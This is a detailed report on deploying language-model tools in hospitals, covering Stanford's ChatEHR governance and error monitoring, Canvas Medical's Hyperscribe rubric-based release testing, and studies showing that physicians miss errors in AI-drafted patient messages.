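The chat's longer pilot began in January 2025 with 15 users and grew to over 150 by June. The team ran two surveys, interviewed 15 clinicians and administrative staff, and showed screenshots and videos to a group of 40 nurses. In response to feedback, it let users choose the time range and data sources, and added records from outside organisations.

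Staff had used SecureGPT heavily for summaries, so the team decided it had to test summaries before a wider release. In a sample from July 2025, summaries contained an average of 2.49 statements that the patient's record did not support. Shah and colleagues do not say what result would have stopped the release. The team presented the pilot's findings to executive leaders in August, got permission, and on 9 September opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners.

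### Fixed tasks and open questions

Stanford governs its automations differently from the chat. An automation applies a fixed prompt to fixed kinds of data to do one job, on a schedule or when something triggers it. Because the job is always the same, clinicians can label the right answers for a set of patients in advance, and the team can measure how often the automation matches them.

Clinicians can ask the chat anything. They might request a summary of a patient's cardiac history or ask what is delaying a discharge. The team sorted about three months of queries by medical task and found 849 groups. Stanford had used MedHELM, a set of 37 benchmarks built around a list of 121 medical tasks, to help choose its models. But only ten of the 20 most common tasks in the chat matched anything on that list, so good benchmark results could not show how well the chat would handle the other ten.

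The count of tasks is approximate because a language model helped sort the queries. Clinicians who checked 100 of the queries agreed with the model's medical labels about 74% of the time.

The chat can also help a hospital find tasks worth automating. Sharp said that when Stanford saw people repeatedly doing the same thing in the chat, it could turn that task into an automation. An automated task is much easier to test, so a hospital that starts with an open-ended chat tool has good reason to automate its frequent, consequential uses.

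### Screening patients for transfer

Stanford runs a 24-bed unit inside Sequoia, a separate hospital in Redwood City, to relieve crowding at its main site. Only some patients are suitable for the unit, and case managers used to search hundreds of charts to find them. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Health Care Launches Innovative AI Tool to Screen Sequoia Patients* (2025) describes how Stanford automated the first part of that search.

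Clinicians first agreed on the criteria, and staff worked out where the EHR held the relevant information. They then built fixed rules in the EHR, but these could not reliably identify some conditions. A language model can also read the doctors' notes to look for conditions such as inflammatory bowel disease or diabetic foot ulcers, and it updates its assessment as patients' health changes. *ChatEHR*, the Shah Lab's own page on the project, reports that the automation narrows about 150 charts to roughly 30 likely candidates. People still review the candidates and arrange any transfer.

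For each new automation, the team builds a test set of patients' records, the prompt and answers that clinicians have agreed on. It reruns the test whenever a developer updates or retires the underlying model, without waiting for the yearly review, and uses the result to decide whether to update or replace the model. Hyperscribe, another AI agent inside an EHR, must also pass controlled tests before each release, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026).

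A model can also fail because it receives the wrong data. The team therefore periodically extracts some of the test patients' records again and compares them with the originals. This check can reveal, for example, that a change to the EHR has cut off laboratory results.

Stanford launched the transfer automation before it was consistently collecting clinicians' feedback during their work, so Shah and colleagues have no figure for how well it performs in live use. Feedback would also cover only the patients the automation flags. Staff no longer review the charts it rejects, about 120 a day, so if one of those patients were suitable for transfer, probably nobody would notice. Stanford could estimate how often this happens by having a case manager check a random sample of the rejected charts every month.

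Missed patients matter more in some of the other automations. One looks for surgical site infections, and Stanford deliberately set it to flag many patients without one, aiming for reviewers to confirm an infection in about 10% of flagged cases. *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) describes a pilot limited to colorectal surgery, with plans to add hysterectomy and 26 other procedures. This staged release is sensible if Stanford tests each new procedure separately, since notes about a hysterectomy may describe infections differently.

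### Training before access

For the chat, Stanford relied more on preparing users. The required video explains the main features, gives advice on writing questions and stresses that clinicians must verify answers before using them in decisions. It also includes testimonials from colleagues. Of 114 people who answered a survey about the video, 99 said it had prepared them to use the chat.

Stanford continued to support users after giving them access. A Microsoft Teams channel carries questions, tips and outage notices, and a shared library holds prompts that work well. Staff also held group sessions for writing and testing prompts, visited users during routine rounds and coached them one to one. Penda added similar support in its active rollout. Stanford did not compare trained and untrained users, so nobody knows how much the training or coaching improved their work.

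The survey cannot show whether clinicians check the answers. Shah and colleagues warn that checking may decline as people get used to the tool, and recommend monitoring how often users open the source documents. They also plan to link each fact in an answer to its place in the record. Without such links, a clinician who wants to verify a statement has to search the chart, which the chat was supposed to make unnecessary. Busy clinicians will sometimes skip that search, however good their training was. Hospitals should build these links before launch if they expect clinicians to verify the answers.

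### Three kinds of monitoring

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford monitors system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means that the software runs without errors and still works when other hospital systems change. Performance means that its output stays accurate as medical practice and data change. Impact means that it still benefits clinicians and patients. The table below shows what Stanford tracks for each.

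| Kind of monitoring | Automations | Open chat |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Records processed, errors, delays, repeat extraction of test records | Response times, errors, active users, types of data used |
| Performance | Results on the labelled test set, clinicians' agreement with the output | Common tasks, user ratings, unsupported statements in a sample of summaries |
| Impact | Follow-up of flagged patients, staff workload, running cost | Estimated time saved, other benefits, running cost |

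A tool can do well on one of these and poorly on another. Of the feedback clinicians gave on the automation that looks for patients who may benefit from inpatient hospice care, 81% agreed with the software. But only 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed were referred. The hospital has no dedicated hospice unit, and some patients or families may have wanted something else, so the low referral rate does not necessarily reflect a fault in the software. Still, a hospital that monitored only accuracy would greatly overestimate how much the automation was changing care.

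Keyes and colleagues recommend that every monitoring plan name the measurements, the dates for reviewing them, the person responsible for acting and the action to take, which may be to modify or withdraw the system. The last two are easy to leave out, and without them a dashboard can show a problem for months while everyone assumes someone else is dealing with it. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that health systems with limited resources may find this work hard to afford.

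### Who approves a new tool

Since 2023, Stanford has put proposals through its Responsible AI Lifecycle, which sorts them into risk tiers and covers each tool from the initial request to monitoring in use. Higher-risk proposals need a full assessment of whether the tool is fair, useful and reliable (a FURM assessment). In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, Shah explained that software that transcribes a Zoom meeting would not need one. Shah and colleagues do not list the criteria for each tier, so other hospitals would have to write their own.

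A FURM assessment can include an ethics review by the group HEAL-AI, which explains in *Our Process* that it aims to finish within 30 days. It interviews eight to ten people, including the tool's developers, clinicians who would use it, and patients. A standing panel of patients, trained by the group in the basics of AI, discusses questions such as consent and whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. The patients and outside ethics experts then review a draft report. According to Stanford HAI, the reviewers also consider whether the tool could widen disparities in care and whether Stanford should tell patients about it.

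The final report goes to Stanford's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether to proceed. HEAL-AI says that its reports sometimes help the organisation refuse a tool. According to Sharp, senior executives sit on the governance committees instead of sending delegates. A committee without senior members may find it hard to refuse a tool that a powerful department wants.

Stanford also placed its data scientists inside the IT organisation, where they work alongside the people who run the EHR, network and cloud services. The data scientists have direct access to academic researchers as well. Shah and colleagues credit this arrangement with taking ChatEHR from an experiment in April 2023 to a full release in September 2025. The arrangement is probably the hardest part for other hospitals to copy. Shah and colleagues thank 110 contributors in addition to the report's many authors,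 while a small hospital may have nobody who can build a labelled test set, let alone rerun it for each new model. Such a hospital could buy its tools and require the vendor to do this work, but it would still need someone able to judge the results.

### How many people used it

About three months after the release, Stanford had seven automations, and 1,075 people had completed the training, equivalent to about 15% of the 7,000 people offered access. Shah and colleagues call all 1,075 "routine users", which seems too broad, because only about 729 people had used the chat in more than one week and roughly 100 used it on a typical day.

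The often-quoted figure of 23,000 sessions probably refers to individual questions and answers. Shah and colleagues define a session as a whole conversation, and for 9 September to 1 December they count 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 responses. Use has grown since then, and by July 2026 Shah Lab counted more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions.

### How Stanford estimated errors

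To estimate errors after the release, the team sampled 10% of conversations, which contained 719 summaries. Software cut each summary into short passages and retrieved the parts of the patient's record most similar to each passage. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether those parts supported every clinical fact in the passage.

The team counted a statement as a hallucination if nothing in the record supported it, such as a mention of an operation the patient never had. It counted a statement as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it, such as a laboratory value given as 5.0 instead of 3.5. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, and half of the summaries had no more than one error of either kind. If the sample was representative, the chat produced roughly 17,000 unsupported statements in summaries alone in under three months.

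Many of these may have been harmless, because the averages count a misattributed note the same as a wrong drug dose. The AI judge can also make mistakes. It is given only the retrieved parts of the record, so it may mark a true statement as a hallucination if the evidence is elsewhere in a long chart. Clinicians could check a few hundred of its verdicts to find out how far to trust it.

The method also doesn't count omissions, so a summary that leaves out a severe allergy could get a perfect score if everything else in it is correct. It doesn't test whether the record itself is right, either. Most importantly, it measures only what the software wrote, not what the clinician then did. Some clinicians will have caught the errors and others will have acted on them, but the error rate doesn't show how often either happened or whether any patient was harmed.

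### The projected $6 million

Stanford's projected first-year saving of $6 million combines reduced costs, staff time and extra revenue. For automations, the finance team built a tool that uses standard assumptions to convert each of these into money. The Sequoia automation saves only about $100,000 in labour, but the team attributes at least $2.4 million a year in extra revenue to it, from 1,700 transfers that free beds at the main hospital. Some of those transfers would presumably have happened anyway, with case managers searching the charts by hand.

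About 100 people each ask the chat three questions a day. If each question saves ten minutes, they save 50 hours a day, worth about $2.2 million a year at $120 an hour, counting all 365 days. The ten minutes is an assumption, and if the saving were three minutes, the benefit would fall to about $660,000 a year.

Stanford's chief information and digital officer, Michael Pfeffer, told a conference that emergency physicians in the pilot spent 40% less time reviewing charts during critical handoffs, according to VentureBeat's *What would it be like to chat with health records*. Shah and colleagues do not use that figure in their estimate.

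Estimates of time saved by the automations are uncertain too. Shah and colleagues estimate that the Sequoia automation saves about four hours a day by avoiding 120 chart reviews, or two minutes per chart. Staff said at its launch that a manual review took five to 20 minutes, which would imply a saving of ten to 40 hours a day. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that saved time often comes in fragments too short for other work. The chat's models cost only about $1,500 a month, but that estimate excludes the cost of the staff who built and maintain the chat.

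None of this shows whether patients did better. In one encouraging case at Stanford, almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify a patient's tumour. The chat then found an outside diagnosis of a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma, which helped specialists reach a definitive diagnosis. To learn whether such cases are common, Stanford would need a comparison group. For transfers, it could compare transferred patients' complications and returns to the main hospital with those of similar patients who stayed there. In Penda's trial, better documented decisions did not lead to a measurable improvement in patients' outcomes, so a benefit at Stanford can't be assumed.

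### What happened to feedback in Brussels

Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its answers. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels put a similar chat inside its EHR, running the model on its own servers, and found that ratings became even less useful once the chat was part of daily work. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, December 2025) describes the project. The hospital declared the software a class IIa medical device, a medium-risk category under European law. Before a new model reaches everyone, clinicians known as champions try it in their own work for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback.

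In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, users rated 47 of 815 eligible responses, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. From May to October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations but left only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of responses. Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew researchers were watching them, while in ordinary use giving feedback competes with looking after patients.

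A fall in complaints is therefore hard to interpret. The software may have improved, but clinicians may also have stopped reporting problems or stopped noticing them. If users rate one response in 100, a fault that spoils 50 responses would receive half a rating on average. An obvious fault would probably receive more, but the most dangerous errors are often plausible, so clinicians may miss them and never report them.

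Ratings are also a poor estimate of how often the software is wrong. In routine use in Brussels, 100 ratings were negative and 90 positive, yet about half the users kept returning every week. At Stanford, about 73% of ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive, although half of the summaries in the checked sample contained at least two unsupported statements. The users who leave ratings are not a random sample, and they may be rating speed or convenience as much as accuracy.

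Griot and colleagues propose reviewing a systematic sample of conversations and using other models to detect unsafe answers. Stanford's 10% sample is similar in that it does not depend on anyone complaining. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) likewise concludes that user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own.

Hospitals should still collect user reports, because they can reveal problems that automated checks miss. In the Brussels pilot, users who gave a negative rating most often said that the assistant had left something out. One physician noticed that it seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology results, and the team traced the problem to how its software indexed them. A model that checked the summaries against the same incomplete data would have missed this omission.

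## Hyperscribe and the testing of each new version

Software that writes consultation notes is harder to retest than Stanford's single-purpose automations, because there are many good ways to write a note. Canvas Medical, a San Francisco company that sells an EHR, has tried to solve this problem for Hyperscribe, its agent that turns the audio of a consultation into structured entries in the patient's chart.

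Hyperscribe does more than an ambient scribe, which only drafts the note. In an example from Fierce Healthcare's *EMR company Canvas Medical launches Hyperscribe, an open source AI copilot*, a doctor examining a child's ear infection tells the parent they are prescribing an antibiotic. Hyperscribe updates the note and drafts the prescription, including the dose and the family's pharmacy. The doctor then reviews the prescription and clicks send. This is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale.

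### From audio to a drafted order

Hyperscribe works through the consultation in short segments of audio while the patient is still in the room. Each segment goes through four stages.

1. Transcription and speaker identification. A speech-to-text service turns the audio into text and labels who is speaking.
2. Detection of instructions. A language model picks out everything that should change the chart, such as a new symptom or a lower dose, and matches each one to a type of command that the EHR can carry out.
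3. Filling in the details. The model turns each instruction into a form with fixed fields, such as drug and dose, and the software looks up the standard codes. The model sees only basic demographics at this stage, which makes it less likely to copy in something from the old chart that nobody mentioned.
4. Generation of commands. The software brings in the full chart and produces the commands, which appear in the note as drafts.

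The cycle takes a median of 8.1 seconds per segment. Hyperscribe can revise earlier drafts as it processes later segments, so a diagnosis that comes up at the end of a visit can change how the note describes the first symptoms.

Canvas Medical's *Can I edit my note during my Hyperscribe session?* recommends that clinicians wait for the "ready for review" message, then check, edit and commit each command. According to the company's *Introduction to Commands*, prescriptions and laboratory orders do not go out until someone commits them. Nobody can delete a committed command, but it can be marked as an error.

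Hospitals should check that their own installation works this way. Canvas Medical's *Commands*, a guide for developers, explains that add-on programs can commit some kinds of command automatically and sign imaging orders and referrals. An add-on that did this to Hyperscribe's drafts would move those actions to A3, perhaps without anyone at the hospital deciding to make that change.

### Why a short list of commands helps

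Canvas Medical's *Which commands does Hyperscribe support?* lists 34 commands. A hospital's safety team could go through all of them in an afternoon and ask what would happen if each one were wrong. It would probably spend longest on those that prescribe a drug, stop a medication or remove an allergy. The team could not check every possible action of an agent that can use any screen a doctor can.

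Fixed fields also let the software reject malformed output and try again. In testing, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note hit at least one error, and retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%, though a completed note can still be wrong.

The separate stages make mistakes easier to trace. One clinician complained that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Canvas traced the mistake to the second stage, where the instructions about speakers were vague. It rewrote the instructions and switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at telling speakers apart. Only two more complaints of this kind followed.

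Limiting the agent to a short list of commands does not prevent every failure. A permitted command can still contain the wrong drug. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, the main account of the project, gives "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a problem needing longer investigation, but does not explain it further. If one patient's information did reach another's chart, the list would not have prevented it.

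Hospitals can shorten the list of commands, but they should test the result. The EHR has a setting that turns off command types, but it applies only to commands that people enter by hand in the note, so a hospital that turns off prescriptions there can't assume that Hyperscribe will stop drafting them. The hospital could instead write its own validation rule, which can block a command before anyone commits it.

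### How clinicians wrote the tests

Canvas requires every change to Hyperscribe to pass a set of tests, called a release gate, before it reaches clinics. The tests use 823 cases, each with a transcript, the note as it stood at the time and the patient's history. Most are excerpts from real consultations with 168 patients, and 87 are synthetic.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 clinicians wrote the scoring rubrics, with two working independently on each case. Each clinician read the case, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and chose the best and the worst. They then listed what a good note should contain and gave each item a weight. A language model could then score any new note against that list without the clinician.

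Canvas checked each rubric by having the model score the clinician's best and worst notes three times each. Canvas accepted the rubric only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed, and Canvas used 1,646 of those, two for each case.

In an invented case, a woman with high blood pressure has felt dizzy on standing since her last dose increase. Her doctor cuts her lisinopril from 20 mg to 10 mg, orders a kidney test and asks her to come back in two weeks. She mentions that her brother has had a stroke. The rubric for this visit has five criteria, which is the usual number. Every rubric must include the last two. The scoring model scores each criterion from 0 to 1.

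| Reward for | Weight | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the change to lisinopril 10 mg | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Linking the dizziness to standing and to the dose increase | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Recording the stroke as the brother's | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Covering everything relevant in the conversation | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Not repeating what the chart already contains | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score | 20 | 90% | 80% |

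The software calculates the score by multiplying each mark by its weight, adding the results and dividing by the total weight. The current version scores (6 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 1) ÷ 20, or 90%. The new version writes a fuller and tidier note but records a stroke the patient never had, so it scores only 80%.

The rubric catches this mistake because the clinician thought to write a criterion for it. Suppose the new version got the stroke right but also drafted a command to remove the patient's penicillin allergy, because she said she had once taken amoxicillin without trouble. No criterion covers the allergy, and the formula cannot subtract marks, so the note could score 100%. Clinicians also wrote their criteria after seeing what existing versions produced, so the rubrics are probably better at catching Hyperscribe's old mistakes than the new ones a different model might make.

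### Seven versions

Canvas ran seven versions through all 823 cases. Each version wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's.

| What changed | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| Structured fields | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
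| Newer underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Cheaper models for simple stages | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Three rounds of work on prompts and structure left the median almost unchanged. It then rose by 11 points when Canvas moved to newer models. If a new model can improve a product this much while the rest stays nearly the same, a worse one could presumably degrade it just as much, so a hospital should treat a change of model as a change of product.

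The median also doesn't show how poor the worst notes were. In the last three versions, three-quarters of the notes scored 80% or more, but the scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points. By a rough calculation, a spread that wide is possible only if more than one note in 20 scored below 50%. A safety committee would learn more from reading some of those notes than from the median.

Canvas compares versions before release, but it's hard to know how strict this gate is because neither account of the project gives a pass mark or describes a version that Canvas refused to release. Canvas also paid for the work, its staff and contractors led it, and four of the clinicians who wrote rubrics are named as authors.

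The clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to score. One reviewer said the rubrics for them "tended to be very generic". This is a serious gap because Hyperscribe drafts prescriptions and orders in the plan. The rubrics also measure only whether the note is faithful to the conversation, not whether patients did better. If a doctor says the wrong dose and Hyperscribe records it accurately, the note deserves full marks.

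The tests for each new version also seem to skip speech recognition, the first stage of the pipeline, since each case starts with a finished transcript. When Canvas changed its speech-to-text service, these tests could not have shown whether the new one worked poorly with strong accents or in noisy rooms. Ekstrom (2026) notes in *Beyond Time Saved* that speech recognition is less accurate for some racial and dialect groups, and that there is little evidence on how scribes perform in consultations that use an interpreter.

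### What users reported

Between September and December 2025, Canvas also collected 107 comments from clinicians using Hyperscribe with patients. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The most common complaint was that Hyperscribe generated commands badly, for example by reducing a treatment plan to one sentence.

The change is encouraging, but the published percentages could reflect as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Feedback was also voluntary and came from early adopters. Canvas argues that these users had not simply lost interest, because comments kept coming and shifted towards requests for new features. That is reasonable, although clinicians who stopped using the product would not have sent any requests.

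Complaints about brief plans almost disappeared after a November release that changed how Hyperscribe detects instructions and structures its fields, but similar changes had barely moved the median test score. Perhaps the rubrics missed an improvement that mattered to users, which would fit the trouble clinicians had in scoring plans. Newer models may also have reached the clinics at about the same time. In either case, Canvas needed both test scores and user feedback. Users also reported that they could not stop a paused recording, a problem that scoring with rubrics would not have revealed.

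### The cost of the gate

Clinicians spent 919 hours over five months preparing the rubrics, including time spent in training. This work cost about $92,000 at the $100 an hour that Shah, Hines and colleagues assume. Generating and scoring the notes for each new version then costs about $3,600 in computing.

Clinicians would need almost 690 hours to read all 8,230 notes from each version, at five minutes a note. The automated scoring takes none of their time, so Canvas can repeat it with every update. But a new command, a new specialty or an unfamiliar kind of mistake needs new criteria, and each accepted rubric took about 18 minutes of a clinician's time. Someone also has to read the low-scoring notes and decide whether a version is safe to release.

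Canvas tried using a language model to write the rubrics too, at two cents each instead of $29.50. To test them, Shah, Hines and colleagues compared how different rubrics ranked the same ten notes. For the last three versions, the model's rankings matched a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rankings matched each other. This was partly because the clinicians agreed less than before, as most notes were now good and differed little. Even with the earlier versions, two clinicians' rubrics put only about three-quarters of pairs of notes in the same order. The model's rubrics are useful for wider coverage, but these results are weak evidence that a model can decide what a good note is.

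Reusing the same cases can also make a new version look better than it is. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied prediction models whose developers accept any update that scores better on the data they used to choose it. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better on fresh data. The figure was 38% to 64% for gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points. The models were not scribes, so the exact figures may not apply to Hyperscribe. Still, the 11-point rise is probably real, while the difference between 94.7% and 94.8% is too small to be meaningful. Canvas should set some cases aside and use them only for the final decision.

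### Updates that nobody announces

A release gate works only if someone knows there is something to test. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that companies hosting language models can change how a model behaves without changing its name or version number. In their small, non-medical test, a database function written by one of Anthropic's models passed every check one day and failed one the next. That could have been chance, but there are documented cases of models' behaviour changing. Anthropic reports in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made its models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback.

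A vendor that tests only its own releases would miss a change like this. It should also rerun a smaller set of cases on a schedule, perhaps every night, and alert someone if the scores fall. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each kind of risk, because a good overall score can hide a serious decline in one area. For Hyperscribe, medication changes and allergies should each have their own threshold.

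### What a hospital can ask for and repeat

A hospital has the most influence before it signs the contract, and it could ask the vendor for the following:

- the pass mark for each release, set before testing, and the name of the person who can refuse one
- results for the exact model the hospital will use, by command and specialty, with examples of the worst notes
- notice of any change to the model, the prompts or the speech-to-text service
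- a way to return to the previous version
- logs that show which stage produced each error

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) supports this kind of arrangement. It proposes automatically running a fixed set of important tests whenever the model or prompts change, and recording whether the organisation accepted the update or rolled it back.

Canvas makes it unusually easy for customers to repeat its tests. The code is open, and the company says researchers can get the de-identified cases through the data repository PhysioNet. Customers can also substitute their own language model or give Hyperscribe custom instructions on how they like their notes. A clinic that does either is running a version that Canvas may never have tested, so it should repeat the tests itself.

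The hospital should also write its own cases and keep them private. Fifty cases with two rubrics each would take clinicians about 30 hours at the pace of Canvas's reviewers. Running each case ten times would bring the computing cost to roughly $220 per version. The hospital would need someone who can operate the software, but it could choose the cases it is most concerned about, such as complicated medication changes or visits with several family members talking.

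Canvas already offers customers a trial before they enable Hyperscribe in production, and that would be a good time to do this. The hospital could also use the trial to check the audio stage, which the 823 cases leave out. Ekstrom suggests first measuring how many words the transcript gets wrong for different languages and accents, then checking whether it identifies the speakers correctly, and only then looking for omissions in the note.

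## AI-drafted patient messages and the errors physicians miss

Canvas tests each version of Hyperscribe before release, but the last check on each prescription is the doctor who reads the draft and clicks send. Most products at A2 depend on the same safeguard. AI-drafted replies to patients' messages are a good test of it because the work is routine and researchers have measured the errors physicians miss.

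Primary care physicians receive almost 50 electronic messages from patients each day, Biro and Ratwani write in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply to the patient's question, and the physician can send it unchanged, edit it or write a new one.

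### Eighteen drafts, four with errors

In April 2025, *npj Digital Medicine* published a simulation by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. The researchers gave 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors:

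- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that understated how urgently a patient with signs of a blood clot needed care
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The 20 physicians in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed the errors in an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the one in the reply about ketoacidosis.

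Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of physicians sent the faulty draft unedited. Two-thirds missed the error, so in roughly a quarter of cases the physician must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that tracks how often clinicians edit drafts could therefore be falsely reassured. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Those edits may have been for tone or length, so a high edit rate doesn't show that anyone checked the medical content.

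In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one faulty reply, at least 14 must have done so and still believed the drafts were safe. Hospitals often ask users whether a new tool seems safe, but these answers would have been of little use in judging the safety of this one.

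The study was small, and it had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many similar mistakes physicians make on their own. In a real clinic, a physician who knows the child may think of diabetes sooner, but one answering messages at the end of a long day may read less carefully.

Evidence from real notes also suggests that clinicians miss many errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the reviewer's findings may be wrong, and the vendor has an interest in the result, but the gap is large.

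### Automation bias in controlled experiments

One explanation Biro and Ratwani offer for their results is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Another is complacency, since people monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, and 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted problem. A third is that a plausible answer makes alternatives harder to see, so a physician who has just read a reply about stomach viruses is less likely to think of diabetes.

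*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that isolated the effect of faulty advice. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

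Physicians who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the three cases with faulty advice, the gap on those cases was about 23 points before adjustment.

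All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training clearly didn't fully protect them from faulty advice. It may have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because there was no untrained group. There was also no group working without AI, so the trial measured the harm of faulty advice relative to good advice, which is a tougher comparison than no advice.

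Clinical experience seems to offer some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Hospitals shouldn't assume that a senior doctor's approval is enough, and they should be especially wary of having the most junior person available check the drafts.

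### How many errors survive review

The number of errors that reach patients depends on three things:

**errors sent = number of drafts × the agent's error rate × the share of errors that reviewers miss**

Biro and colleagues set the error rate in their simulation at 4 in 18 drafts, so estimating how many errors would reach real patients requires an assumed rate. If 5% of drafts contained an error, 50 out of 1,000 would be faulty. If physicians missed 66.6% of those, as in the simulation, about 33 faulty replies would reach patients and physicians would catch about 17.

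Suppose the same physicians get more drafts and have less time for each. The first row below uses the detection rate from the simulation. The other two rows use lower rates, which are invented to show the effect.

| Drafts | Faulty drafts at 5% | Share caught | Faulty replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 33% | 33 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 25% | 75 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 15% | 170 |

Four times as many drafts lead to about five times as many faulty replies. Most of the increase comes from volume, which would have brought the total to 133 even if physicians had stayed equally alert. Reduced alertness adds relatively few errors when reviewers already miss two-thirds of them. It matters more for careful reviewers, since the number of errors sent doubles if someone who catches 95% of them slips to 90%.

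The same arithmetic suggests that a hospital with weak review should improve the drafts first. If the vendor cut the error rate from 5% to 3%, 30 faulty replies would reach patients even if physicians approved all 1,000 drafts unread, compared with 33 at the original error rate with review.

This is a poor argument for dropping review because the formula counts a misspelled drug name and a missed case of ketoacidosis equally. A hospital should do the calculation separately for each kind of serious error. In the simulation, 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the ketoacidosis reply, so if a clinic's software made four mistakes like that in a year, about three would reach patients. The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers add to drafts that were correct.

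### From doing the task to supervising it

A physician who answers a message without AI has to read it, think about what might be wrong and decide what to say. When AI has drafted a reply, much of that work appears to be done already, and the physician's job becomes judging the draft, which takes a different kind of attention.

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI agents. The participants expected agents to relieve them of documentation, scheduling and coordination, but they also expected to spend time monitoring the software, correcting it and handling cases it couldn't, which Mache and colleagues call "second-order workload". "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. Another worried about never being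 finished, because the agent would keep running after the shift ended.

Simpler tools already provide some evidence of this extra work. In a separate simulation by Biro and Ratwani's team, physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note drafted by an ambient scribe. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a similar concern about message drafts. A hospital that counts the minutes saved on writing should subtract the minutes spent checking, and at high volumes it may need extra staff just for checking.

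Participants also expected to remain responsible for whatever the agent did. Mache and colleagues argue that professionals can't reasonably take full responsibility for actions they can't observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. But a physician with 50 drafts waiting can observe and interrupt each one and still may not have time to do either properly, so formal control is a weak basis for blaming them.

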